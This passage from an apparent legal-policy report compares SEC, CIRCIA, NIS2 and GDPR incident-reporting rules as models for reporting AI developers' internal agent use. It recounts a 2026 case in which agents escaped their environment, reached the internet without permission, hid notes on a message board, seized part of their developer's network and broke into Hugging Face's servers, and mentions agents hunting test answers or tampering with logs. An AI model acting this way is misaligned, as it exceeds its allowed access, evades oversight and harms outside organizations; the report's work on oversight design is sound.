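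Good news can also be as material as bad news under this test. If agents let a listed developer release products in half the time, investors would probably consider that important. A company could therefore tell investors a lot about how internal AI use raises its profits and little about how it supervises the agents. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risk would care more about the supervision.

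### Listed and private developers

Most disclosure duties apply only to companies that sell shares to the public or have a class of registered shares. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started as private companies. Since late 2025 the press has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plan to sell shares to the public.

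A reported plan to list shares does not create any duty, but the duties increase as a company moves toward a listing. Outsiders cannot always tell how far a plan has gone, because the SEC lets a company submit a draft registration statement confidentially and wait to publish it until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

| Developer's position | What it must tell investors |
|---|---|
| Private, not selling shares | Usually nothing |
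| Private, selling shares to investors or staff | No lies or half-truths; staff must receive information on risks and finances if share awards are large |
| Selling shares to the public | Material risks and other required facts, with liability for leaving them out |
| Listed | Regular reports on the business, including known trends and material risks; no lies or half-truths |

The ban on securities fraud applies to private companies too, because it covers the purchase or sale of "any security", including shares that trade on no exchange. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never went public, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. A private AI developer could face the same kind of case if it told investors that no internal model had ever escaped its controls when one had.

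A private developer can usually choose what to tell investors, and it often tells them in confidence. Large investors can demand information about internal models as a condition of investing, but the public will not see it. A private company must register its shares with the SEC and start regular reporting if it has more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 shareholders of record or at least 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Staff who received shares as pay generally do not count, so a developer can grow very large without reaching the shareholder limits.

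Disclosures by listed shareholders reveal little about how AI developers use their own systems internally. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic. These shareholders must report on their stakes to the extent that the stakes matter to their own investors, which may mean reporting gains and losses in value. A serious accident at OpenAI or Anthropic might be material to those investors, but routine internal use almost certainly would not be.

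A rule based on investor materiality would treat the same internal deployment differently depending on how the developer raised its money. That difference makes sense for protecting investors, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the deployment is.

### A regulator or the public as the audience

A legislature could keep the structure of *TSC* but replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable regulator. A use would be material if there were a substantial likelihood that the regulator would consider it important in deciding whether to ask questions, inspect the company or order it to stop. The size of the company would no longer matter. In the example above, the regulator would compare the possible $10 billion in harm with the harms it exists to prevent, and would find a 2% chance of that harm alarming.

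The total mix of information would also change. A regulator needs less from each new report if it already receives quarterly summaries, incident reports and test results than if it receives only a paragraph every three months. Too much information could still overwhelm a regulator, particularly a state office with few people able to interpret a safety test.

A test based on a reasonable member of the public would be harder to apply. Investors are deciding whether to buy, sell or vote their shares, but a member of the public might use the information to choose a product, vote in an election or prepare for a cyberattack, and the same fact may be vital for one of these purposes and useless for another. The answer would also depend on the person's view of AI, since someone who expects it to end humanity would consider almost any internal use important, while someone who sees it as ordinary software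 would consider few uses important. A law would have to name the decision, for example whether people near a laboratory or companies connected to its network should take precautions.

If a legislature replaced investors with another audience, it could no longer rely on most of the case law. Fifty years of decisions give securities lawyers some idea of what courts consider material, and those decisions exist largely because shareholders who lose money have a reason to sue. Shareholders can also use share prices as evidence. Dunshee (2024) points out that regulators and investors often cite a sharp move in the share price after news comes out to argue that the company should have disclosed it earlier. Companies can study how the market reacted to similar news from their competitors when they decide what to report.

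An internal deployment that endangers the public may produce no such evidence. Nobody outside the company learns of it unless something goes wrong, and even then the share price may barely move. Because SB 53 keeps the summaries confidential and allows only the Attorney General to sue, disputes over what companies should have told the state may never lead to a published judgment.

The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, has a materiality test for a government audience. It defines a false statement as material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment, or could influence it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about unqualified staff at a mental health clinic, the Supreme Court said that if officials regularly pay claims despite knowing that a requirement has been broken, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

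This approach would give courts a practical basis for judging materiality, but if a regulator received reports about internal AI agents and never acted on them, developers could cite its inaction as evidence that such reports were immaterial. A new office with a small staff could easily fail to act on reports without having decided that the risks were acceptable.

Regulators would have to supply much of the missing guidance. New York's new office could do so by rule, and other states could publish anonymized examples of internal uses they considered material and uses they did not. Bulletin 99 did something similar for accounting errors, but the SEC staff could draw on more than two decades of court decisions when writing it.

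## The SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires a listed company to publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The rule uses the investor test of materiality. Companies judge their own incidents, as AI developers do under SB 53, but they must publish the ones they judge material. Listed companies have been subject to the rule since December 18, 2023, and their filings show how they use this discretion.

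### From discovery to disclosure

Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compares the form to a breaking news bulletin. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require the form, while others, including cybersecurity incidents, require it only if the company considers them material.

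The four business days start when the company decides, after investigating, that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. Suppose it discovers a break-in on Monday, March 2, 2026. If it judges the break-in material on March 12, its report is due on March 18. If it takes until April 9 to decide, the report is due on April 15, more than six weeks after the discovery. If it decides that the break-in is immaterial, it never has to report.

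A company must make this decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but some commenters feared that this would push companies to decide before they had enough information. The SEC (2023) gave examples of unreasonable delay when it adopted the rule. A board committee may not delay its meeting past the time it normally needs to convene. A company may not revise its procedures to justify a later decision, for instance by extending its deadlines for assessing an incident's severity. It also may not wait for complete information if it already knows enough to decide, such as when it knows that intruders have taken large amounts of particularly important data.

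The rule is weaker against companies whose normal procedures are slow. The SEC wrote that following "normal internal practices" and disclosure procedures is enough to show good faith. A company whose security staff usually take a month to brief its lawyers could therefore argue that a month is reasonable.

Some commenters wanted companies to report only after containing the incident, others proposed deadlines of 15 business days or 30 days, and others wanted to move the disclosures into quarterly and annual reports. The SEC rejected periodic reports because a company that judged an incident material early in a quarter might then disclose it at the same time as one that decided at the end. It considered four days workable because a company would gather most of the necessary information while deciding on materiality. This is a good reason not to start such a short period at discovery, but starting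 it at the materiality decision leaves no fixed limit on the time between discovery and disclosure.

The SEC also declined to ban insiders from trading between the materiality decision and disclosure. It noted that existing law already forbids trading on material nonpublic information, and considered the risk low because so little time passes between a material incident and its disclosure. But the limit of four business days starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, and the time before that decision has no fixed limit. In the example above, executives could know about the break-in for weeks before the market did. The SEC cited evidence that late reports of cyberattacks can leave shares mispriced, and that hackers, employees and others can profit by trading before disclosure.

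Companies can warn others about a threat without triggering the deadline for public disclosure. The SEC said that sharing information about a threat with the government or with similar companies does not in itself mean that the company has judged the incident material. A comparable rule for AI would let a developer alert a possible victim at once and decide later whether it had to report the incident publicly.

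### What the report contains and when it can wait

The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC's proposal would also have required companies to disclose whether the incident was ongoing, whether it had compromised data, and how far repairs had progressed. The SEC dropped these items after commenters warned that the details could help attackers. Companies may leave out technical information about their defenses or planned response if publishing it would hamper that response. If a company does not yet know something that the report requires, it must say so in the report and file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

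AI developers also object that disclosure could help attackers. The SEC addressed this concern by letting companies omit technical details, but that would work only partly for AI developers. Investors mainly need to know how badly an incident has hurt the company, whereas a safety regulator needs technical details such as how an agent escaped and what permissions it had.

A company that considers an incident material can delay reporting it only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The Attorney General can grant a delay of up to 30 days, then up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. The maximum is 120 days unless the SEC grants a further exemption. Other agencies that want a delay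 must ask the Attorney General. Telecommunications companies have a separate, shorter exception to fit the rules on breaches of customer data.

This arrangement lets the company decide whether an incident matters, but not whether secrecy is justified. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer decides for itself what to redact from its public documents. A law requiring public reports on internal AI use could give that decision to an official instead.

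### The SEC's case against a numerical trigger

A few commenters wanted to replace the materiality test with a number, such as a percentage of revenue or a fixed dollar amount. The SEC refused because an incident can be material without crossing any financial threshold. Damage to a company's reputation may be hard to measure, and a theft of information may cost the company little but still be material because of "the scope or nature of harm to individuals, customers, or others".

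That phrase seems to bring the public into the test, but only indirectly. The SEC also wrote that materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would view the incident's impact on the company. Under that test, harm to customers matters because they may leave or sue the company.

The SEC's objection is convincing against using a number in place of judgment, but not against using one to supplement it, as Bulletin 99 does with its 5% threshold. If companies had to report every incident above a certain cost, they would have less room to argue that their largest losses were immaterial, and they would still have to judge whether smaller incidents were material.

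### What companies filed

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton found 11 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by March 28, 2024, and nine of them identified no material impact (Morrison, 2024, *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*). These nine may have preferred filing an unnecessary report to being accused of filing late.

The SEC's staff disliked this practice. On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, who then led the division that reviews company filings, asked companies to report an incident under a different item if they considered it immaterial or had not yet decided. His statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), suggested Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. Gerding warned that investors could otherwise mistake trivial incidents for serious ones, and vice versa. The statement had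 no legal force, but companies followed it. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted the filings before and after it.

| | Before the statement | After the statement, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that filed under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Companies that filed under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |
| Item 1.05 filers that identified a material impact in their first report | 2 | 5 |

Between four and five companies a month disclosed incidents under Item 1.05 or Item 8.01 before the statement, and about five a month did afterward, counting Item 1.05 filings from December 18, 2023, and Item 8.01 filings from January 2024. The statement therefore seems to have changed which item companies used more than how many disclosed. Item 1.05 filings also became more informative, since more than half of the later filers identified a material impact at once, compared with about one in eight earlier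 filers.

Another law firm's count supports this. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 41 companies had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 15 under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01. The 15 matches the increase in Debevoise's count, from 11 companies in March 2024 to 26 in its later count.

Companies have continued to prefer voluntary filing. In August 2026, for example, Levi Strauss used Item 8.01, the voluntary item, to report that an intruder had used deception to get into three employees' computers and had taken company information. By May 2026, 29 companies had used the mandatory Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01, including five that had used both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), which reported an update of Debevoise's count. If the totals are comparable, only three more companies used Item 1.05 between the end of 2024 and May 2026,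 while 16 more used Item 8.01. It is unclear from the totals whether serious incidents became rarer or companies became slower to call them material.

Companies that did file under Item 1.05 were fairly quick, taking a median of 4.5 business days from detection to disclosure and an average of 7.88. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, although the four-day deadline starts only when a company determines that an incident is material. But these figures cover only incidents that companies chose to report as material. They would exclude a company that took three months to decide that an incident was immaterial.

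Half of the 26 companies later amended their filings. One had blamed a foreign state for its breach and then found that a criminal group was responsible. Such errors support the SEC's decision to give companies time to investigate, although companies can also correct an early report by amending it.

### The SEC's questions to AT&T

After its May 2024 statement, the staff sent 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05. It questioned some of them for using the item before deciding that their incidents were material, and it asked for more detail about harm beyond the immediate financial effects.

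The letter to AT&T concerned a theft of phone and text-message records for nearly all of its customers. AT&T had disclosed the theft under Item 1.05 in July 2024 but had not yet determined whether it was reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. The staff asked why AT&T had used that item. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impacts to describe, and the staff disagreed.

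This exchange is hard to reconcile with Gerding's statement, in which he accepted that an incident could be so significant that a company would judge it material before knowing its impact. It also shows the limits of a test based on what matters to investors. The theft of almost every customer's call records was clearly important to the public, yet the staff doubted whether it belonged in the mandatory category.

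The staff's letters did not always make a report more useful. In January 2024 the staff asked V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, to describe all the material impacts of a cyberattack. Two weeks later V.F. amended its filing to say more about the scope of the attack, but it added no material impacts. The letters also went only to companies that had already disclosed an incident, so a company that had wrongly judged its incident immaterial and not disclosed it would not have received one.

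### Enforcement and the SolarWinds case

By February 2025 the SEC had brought no enforcement actions under Item 1.05, according to Debevoise. Its main cases on cyber disclosures concerned earlier conduct and relied on older rules.

In October 2024 four technology companies settled charges that they had misled investors about intrusions. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, according to Security Magazine's *4 organizations charged with misleading cyber disclosures*. The cases came from an investigation into companies possibly affected by the compromise of SolarWinds' Orion software.

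Unisys paid the most, and its case is the most relevant to internal AI use. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Settlements with Four Issuers regarding Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024), the SEC alleged that intruders had been in Unisys's systems for a combined 16 months and had taken seven gigabytes of data. Unisys knew of the compromise but described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical in two annual reports. This resembles the shareholders' claim against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. The SEC also found that Unisys lacked effective ways to report potentially material incidents to senior managers and the people who decided on disclosure.

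The SEC brought a similar case against the bank Flagstar in December 2024. After an attack in January 2021, Flagstar announced that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. The SEC alleged that the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and account balances. The bank corrected its announcement about two weeks later. Its decision-makers had received regular updates, but its procedures did not specify who should judge materiality, which factors to consider or how to record the result. Flagstar paid $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

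The SEC's most ambitious cybersecurity case failed. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had lied about the company's security practices and risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, this was the first time the SEC had sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including the claim that weak cybersecurity violated the rules on internal accounting controls. The SEC dropped the remaining claims on November 20, 2025, and cannot bring them again.

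The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) cautioned that the dismissal did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases, but Morrison Foerster interpreted the dismissal as a retreat from aggressive enforcement. The judge's ruling also suggests that a legislature should not expect a regulator to police AI safety through accounting rules. A legislature that wants the regulator to oversee how developers control their internal agents should grant that power explicitly.

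### The rule in 2026

The rule was still in force when Merken and Scarcella described it in September 2026, but the SEC had become less committed to cyber disclosure. Commissioners Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce voted against the rule in 2023. In October 2024 they dissented from the settlements with Unisys and the other three companies. They saw the companies as victims of an attack and questioned how useful the Item 1.05 disclosures were. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the SEC later withdrew proposed cybersecurity rules for investment advisers and other financial firms, which raised doubts about the future of the 2023 rule.

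In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, which governs much of the content of company reports. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026), he asked for ideas by April 13 on how to require companies to disclose material information without also requiring immaterial information. The review does not directly cover Item 1.05, which is part of Form 8-K, but Regulation S-K does contain Item 106, the part of the 2023 rules that requires companies to describe each year how they manage and oversee cyber risk.

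BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists a simpler Item 106 among the possible reforms, citing a concern that the current version may be "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". That objection is reasonable for a rule meant to inform investors, but in a law on catastrophic risk, pressure on developers to improve their practices would be a benefit.

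### A company-decided clock for internal AI use

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would have to report an AI failure that had a meaningful effect on its business, such as a model that mispriced loans or an outage that interrupted service. A change to a model alone would not require a report. They prefer this focus on business effects to technical thresholds because courts and investors already understand it.

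The proposal's main weakness for internal use is that the duty to disclose would depend on the effect on the business. A developer that gives an agent control of its training code has suffered no failure and lost no money, so it would have nothing to report. The proposal does suggest that companies review certain changes, including changes to a model's safeguards, to see whether they require a filing, but the answer would still depend on the business effect. The duty would also apply only to listed companies, which is why Strauss and colleagues want to make it harder for large companies to stay private.

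Data from Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies would not fill the disclosure gap voluntarily. They collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify those with enough text. About two-thirds were positive in tone, and the filings rarely discussed safety. They nevertheless judge that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", because companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form. The speed of the Item 1.05 filings is consistent with this, but the filings don't show how many material incidents companies left out.

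A legislature could keep the SEC's deadline but put a regulator in the investor's place. For the Hugging Face breach, the due date would have depended on when OpenAI judged the matter material. If it had done so on Monday, July 20, when it linked its agents to the breach, the report would have been due on July 24, three days after OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. If it had instead judged the agent's unauthorized internet access on May 26 material that day, the report would have been due on June 1, almost six weeks before the breach.

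The clock alone would not have led to that earlier decision, because OpenAI's staff did not pass on the warnings from May effectively. Starting the clock at a formal decision, rather than at discovery as SB 53 does, favors companies that pass on warnings slowly. To counter this, a law could require developers to have a procedure for passing on warnings and treat the lack of one as a violation, as the SEC did with Unisys and Flagstar.

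It could also set a deadline for the decision. With a limit of ten business days after any employee reports an escape, OpenAI would have had to decide by June 9 and, if it judged the escape material, report it by June 15, still almost four weeks before the breach. Developers would sometimes have to decide on incomplete evidence, but they could amend their reports, as half of the first Item 1.05 filers did.

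Routine internal use is harder to fit into this system because it often has no date of discovery. An agent may take over more of a company's research each week without there being a day when someone would ask whether the change was material. To address a similar problem, the SEC's original proposal would have required a company to describe a series of small, undisclosed cyber incidents in its next periodic report if they became material in total. An AI law could likewise require a materiality decision every quarter, with the developer's last report as the baseline.

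The regulator would still see only the decisions that favored disclosure. An AI law could also require developers to confidentially file a short explanation of each decision not to disclose. If OpenAI had filed one about the internet access in May, investigators in July could have read why it considered the access unimportant.

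## Cyber reporting rules with listed and numerical triggers

Some cyber rules require organizations to report incidents to an authority instead of to investors. Whether an incident must be reported depends mainly on its effects, such as an outage, data theft or financial loss, and the deadlines are set in hours. Examples are the proposed US rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 law, the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, and the GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches.

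### CIRCIA's four effects

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers organizations in sectors such as health care, water and communications. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which proposed a rule in April 2024. Under CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), an organization would have to report a "substantial" cyber incident, meaning one that leads to any of the following:

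- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company.

The report would be due 72 hours after the organization reasonably believes such an incident has occurred. An organization that pays a ransom would have to report the payment within 24 hours. Organizations would not need to know an incident's cause before reporting it, but they would have to send a supplement if they later learned something substantially new.

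The organization still has to judge whether an incident's effects were "substantial" or "serious." CISA would expect a report if an attack kept customers out of a service for an extended period, but usually not if a public website went down for a few minutes. The organization's engineers can often make this judgment without considering how an investor would see the effects.

Access through a compromised supplier is reportable even if it does little damage. Congress was reacting to attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which a single supplier exposed many customers. Each customer's loss may be minor, but CISA needs all their reports to see how far the attack has spread.

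CISA also declined to limit the rule to known methods of attack, because it wants to learn about new ones. The same reasoning applies to AI. In 2026, OpenAI's agents left one another notes on a hidden message board, which a list of known kinds of misbehavior drawn up in 2025 might well have omitted.

The proposal would work badly for internal AI use partly because it covers only actual effects, so an organization would not have to report an attack that its defenses stopped. CISA saw good reasons for covering near misses but concluded that the statute did not allow it.

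The proposal also places the duty to report on the victim. If one company's AI agent broke into another company's systems, the second company might have to report the intrusion, but the first would have to report only if it suffered a listed effect itself. Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI in a report filed within 72 hours, because it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

Finally, the proposal excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. CISA's example is an authorized security test that accidentally causes an outage. The exclusion would not cover the breach of Hugging Face, which had not requested a test. But OpenAI could have argued that it covered the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, since OpenAI had asked them to practice hacking. An AI law would need to limit any such exclusion to incidents inside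 the test environment.

### Industry objections and the delayed final rule

CISA estimated that its rule would cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two reports for every three organizations. It estimated the cost to industry at $1.4 billion, or about $4,400 per organization over the whole period. The largest part is the cost of reading and understanding the rule, not of filing reports. A law that covered only a handful of AI developers would avoid most of that cost.

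Companies objected to the number of organizations covered and predicted that the definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also complained that the rule would collect sensitive information from victims and did too little to align with other federal reporting requirements. CISA counted more than three dozen already in effect.

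The complaint about duplication is well founded. CISA's proposal would accept a report made to another agency only if the report were substantially similar and the two agencies had signed an agreement. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The fear of a flood of reports is harder to assess. CISA thought its threshold was high enough to keep out routine incidents, but a single attack on a popular supplier could still produce thousands of reports.

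CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It planned public meetings for spring 2026, but a funding lapse delayed them until June, and it then aimed to finish the rule in September (Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026)). Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) think the meetings may hint at changes to the proposal (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The 72-hour duty has therefore produced no reports more than four years after Congress passed it, and nobody yet knows whether the predicted flood of reports will come.

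### NIS2's numerical triggers

NIS2 requires organizations in important sectors to report "significant" incidents to national authorities. For digital businesses such as cloud companies, data centers, search engines and social networks, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines the word by a list. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, any of the following:

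- a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower;
- the theft of the company's trade secrets;
- a person's death or considerable damage to a person's health.

Unauthorized access that the company suspects is malicious also counts if it could cause severe operational disruption. The regulation adds thresholds for each type of business. A cloud company, for instance, must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

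The threshold is €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower, so it never exceeds €500,000. A company with a turnover of €4 million must report a loss above €200,000. For any turnover of €10 million or more, the threshold is €500,000, which is 0.005% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The investor test of materiality has no such cap, so a larger company can suffer a larger loss before it matters to shareholders.

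The regulation also specifies which losses count. They include overtime, legal and forensic costs, compensation to customers and lost revenue, but not fines, insurance premiums or later security upgrades. A company that doesn't know the amount must estimate it. These details reduce argument, but a company may need weeks to reach a reliable figure, and the words "capable of causing" mean it must also forecast losses that haven't yet occurred.

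These words make NIS2 broader than CIRCIA. In the Commission's example, an intruder has entered a network to disrupt it later, and the company must report the intrusion even though nothing has stopped working. The trade-secret trigger would probably also cover the theft of an unreleased model's weights from a developer such as Google, which runs a search engine and a cloud service. SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to injury or catastrophe.

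### Counting recurring incidents together

Under Article 4 of the regulation, small incidents count as one significant incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together exceed the limit for financial loss. The Commission reasons that repeated failures can reveal serious weaknesses in a company's security.

Suppose a cloud company with a turnover of €50 million loses €300,000 on February 3 after an intruder uses a badly configured login system. The loss is below the €500,000 limit, and the incident has no other listed effect, so the company does not have to report it. On June 10 another intruder exploits the same fault, and the company loses €260,000. The two losses total €560,000, so the company must now report the two incidents as one. It would not have to report either incident if the second intrusion had happened on September 10, more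 than six months after the first, or if it had exploited an unrelated fault.

This rule addresses a problem that SB 53 leaves open, which is that a developer can treat each of many small changes as immaterial. But the rule adds up only the incidents' costs, so two intrusions that each came close to causing severe disruption would not count together unless their combined costs exceeded the limit. The company also decides whether the incidents share an apparent cause, and it can avoid reporting them by describing the causes narrowly.

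An AI law could count events instead of losses, for example by requiring a report whenever agents leave their permitted environment twice within six months for the same apparent reason. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission on May 26, 2026, and had done so again by July 8, three days before they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the cause was the same, the July escape would have met this test. But OpenAI's security team received no alert until July 19, so a deadline that started when the company learned of the escape would not have produced a report before the breach.

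Grouping incidents by cause can also reduce the number of reports. About 1,200 agents found the message board at OpenAI, and a rule that counted each agent as a separate incident would have been absurd.

### Early warning, then full report

Under Article 23(4) of NIS2, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact, within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that notification. Financial firms in the EU also report in three stages, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 (2024) calls an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. The delegated regulation also provides for voluntary notices of significant cyber threats.

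Under the NIS2 regulation, a company counts as aware of an incident once an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. It must make this assessment promptly after noticing a suspicious event or hearing of one from someone else, such as a customer or journalist. A company can still gain some time by assessing slowly, but the reporting period starts whether or not it has reached a conclusion about materiality.

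Staged reports resolve much of the conflict between speed and accuracy, because the early warning isn't expected to be complete. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures about the Hugging Face breach came close to the NIS2 schedule. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the early warning would have been due on July 21, the notification on July 23 and the final report on August 23. OpenAI made its first statement on July 21 and published its full account on August 26. A developer could probably meet such deadlines for most incidents once it knew about them.

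### Over-reporting and under-reporting under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, an organization must notify its data protection authority of a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This low threshold produces a very large number of notices. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) found an average of 443 a day across the European Economic Area and the UK in the year to January 27, 2026, up 22% from 363, or roughly 160,000 a year. The law firm extrapolated for countries that supplied only partial data, and some countries published none.

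DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated" and thinks they want to concentrate on serious incidents. This suggests a heavy workload, but we can't tell from the number of notices how many were unnecessary. The increase may reflect more attacks, more press attention or newer laws that have made companies more careful about reporting.

There is also weak evidence of under-reporting. A year earlier, when the daily average had risen only from 335 to 363, DLA Piper (2025) suggested that organizations were becoming wary of notifying because a notice can lead to investigations, fines and claims for compensation. DLA Piper inferred this from a total that had still grown by 8% and did not measure unreported breaches. Over-reporting and under-reporting may well occur at once, with careful organizations reporting trivial breaches and others hiding serious ones. Raising the threshold would reduce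 only the trivial reports.

In November 2025 the European Commission nevertheless proposed raising this threshold in its Digital Omnibus package. Organizations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. They would file through a single portal that also handled reports under NIS2 and the rules for financial firms. The portal would reduce duplicate paperwork without keeping any breach from the authorities, but the higher threshold would mean that some breaches were no longer reported to them. The proposal shows how a threshold can rise when needless reports are visible but nobody can count the reports that should have been made.

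The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council then prepared to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council also wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organizations must notify, but no obligation had changed by November 3 (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

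### Comparison with a materiality standard

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline runs from | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed) | Any of four actual effects | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
| NIS2 regulation | Listed effects, actual or possible | Awareness after an initial assessment | 24 hours | National authority |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
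| SEC's Item 1.05 | Material to investors | The company's decision that it is material | Four business days | Public |

The rules based on effects are faster mainly because their deadlines start earlier. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on March 2, 2026, and by noon on March 3 reasonably believes that it has lost a large amount of data. Under CISA's proposal, its report would be due by noon on March 6. Under Item 1.05, the company could take weeks to determine that the incident is material, and its four business days to report would start only then.

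These rules are also clearer, but only where they use numbers. It is easy to tell whether a cloud service was down for more than 30 minutes. CIRCIA's "substantial loss" is about as vague as "material", but CISA has published examples and encourages organizations that are unsure to report anyway or ask. Reporting when unsure is easier because CIRCIA exempts reports from public disclosure and gives organizations some protection from liability for filing them, which also reduces the fear that DLA Piper thinks discourages GDPR notices.

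Whether a materiality standard or a list of triggers is more likely to miss a case depends on the incident. SEC staff doubted that the theft of call records from AT&T belonged under Item 1.05. CISA's proposal would almost certainly cover such a theft, because a large-scale data breach would typically count as substantial under it. But a materiality standard can cover an event that nobody thought to list, whereas the criteria in the NIS2 regulation are exhaustive. A legislature could reduce this problem by adding a general clause for other serious effects, though this would make the rule somewhat less clear.

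### Effects to list for internal AI use

A list of reporting triggers for AI developers should require the company that runs the model to report, regardless of who suffers the harm. The Hugging Face breach suggests at least three effects that would have been reportable at different times.

| Listed effect | Event in 2026 | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its permitted environment | Internet access on May 26 | Late May |
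| Agents disrupt the developer's own services | Outage on July 4 | By July 5 |
| An agent enters another organization's systems | Commands on Hugging Face's servers from July 11 | July 20 |

Under a 24-hour early-warning rule, a report on the internet access would have been due by June 1, provided the team that noticed the access passed on the warning.

Other suitable effects are copying model weights without authorization, tampering with logs or monitoring software, and making unauthorized changes to another model's training data or safety tests. A developer can establish most of these from its own records. The list should omit the NIS2 regulation's requirement that the access be "suspectedly malicious", because an agent that breaks into a server to find test answers may not fit that description.

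A financial limit would be less useful, since an agent can escape or falsify a log without costing anyone much money. A low threshold would also be easier to manage than the GDPR's. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. If five developers each reported 80 such incidents, the 400 reports would be fewer than European data protection authorities receive on an average day. The number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, but grouping incidents by cause would limit it.

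### Risks without an early effect

CISA expects incident reports to help mainly by warning other organizations before the same attack hits them. This works when similar incidents happen repeatedly. Several AI developers had agents escape from tests in 2026, so an early report from one might have helped the others. But a report comes too late when the first serious effect is the catastrophe itself, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a helpful-only model helped someone build.

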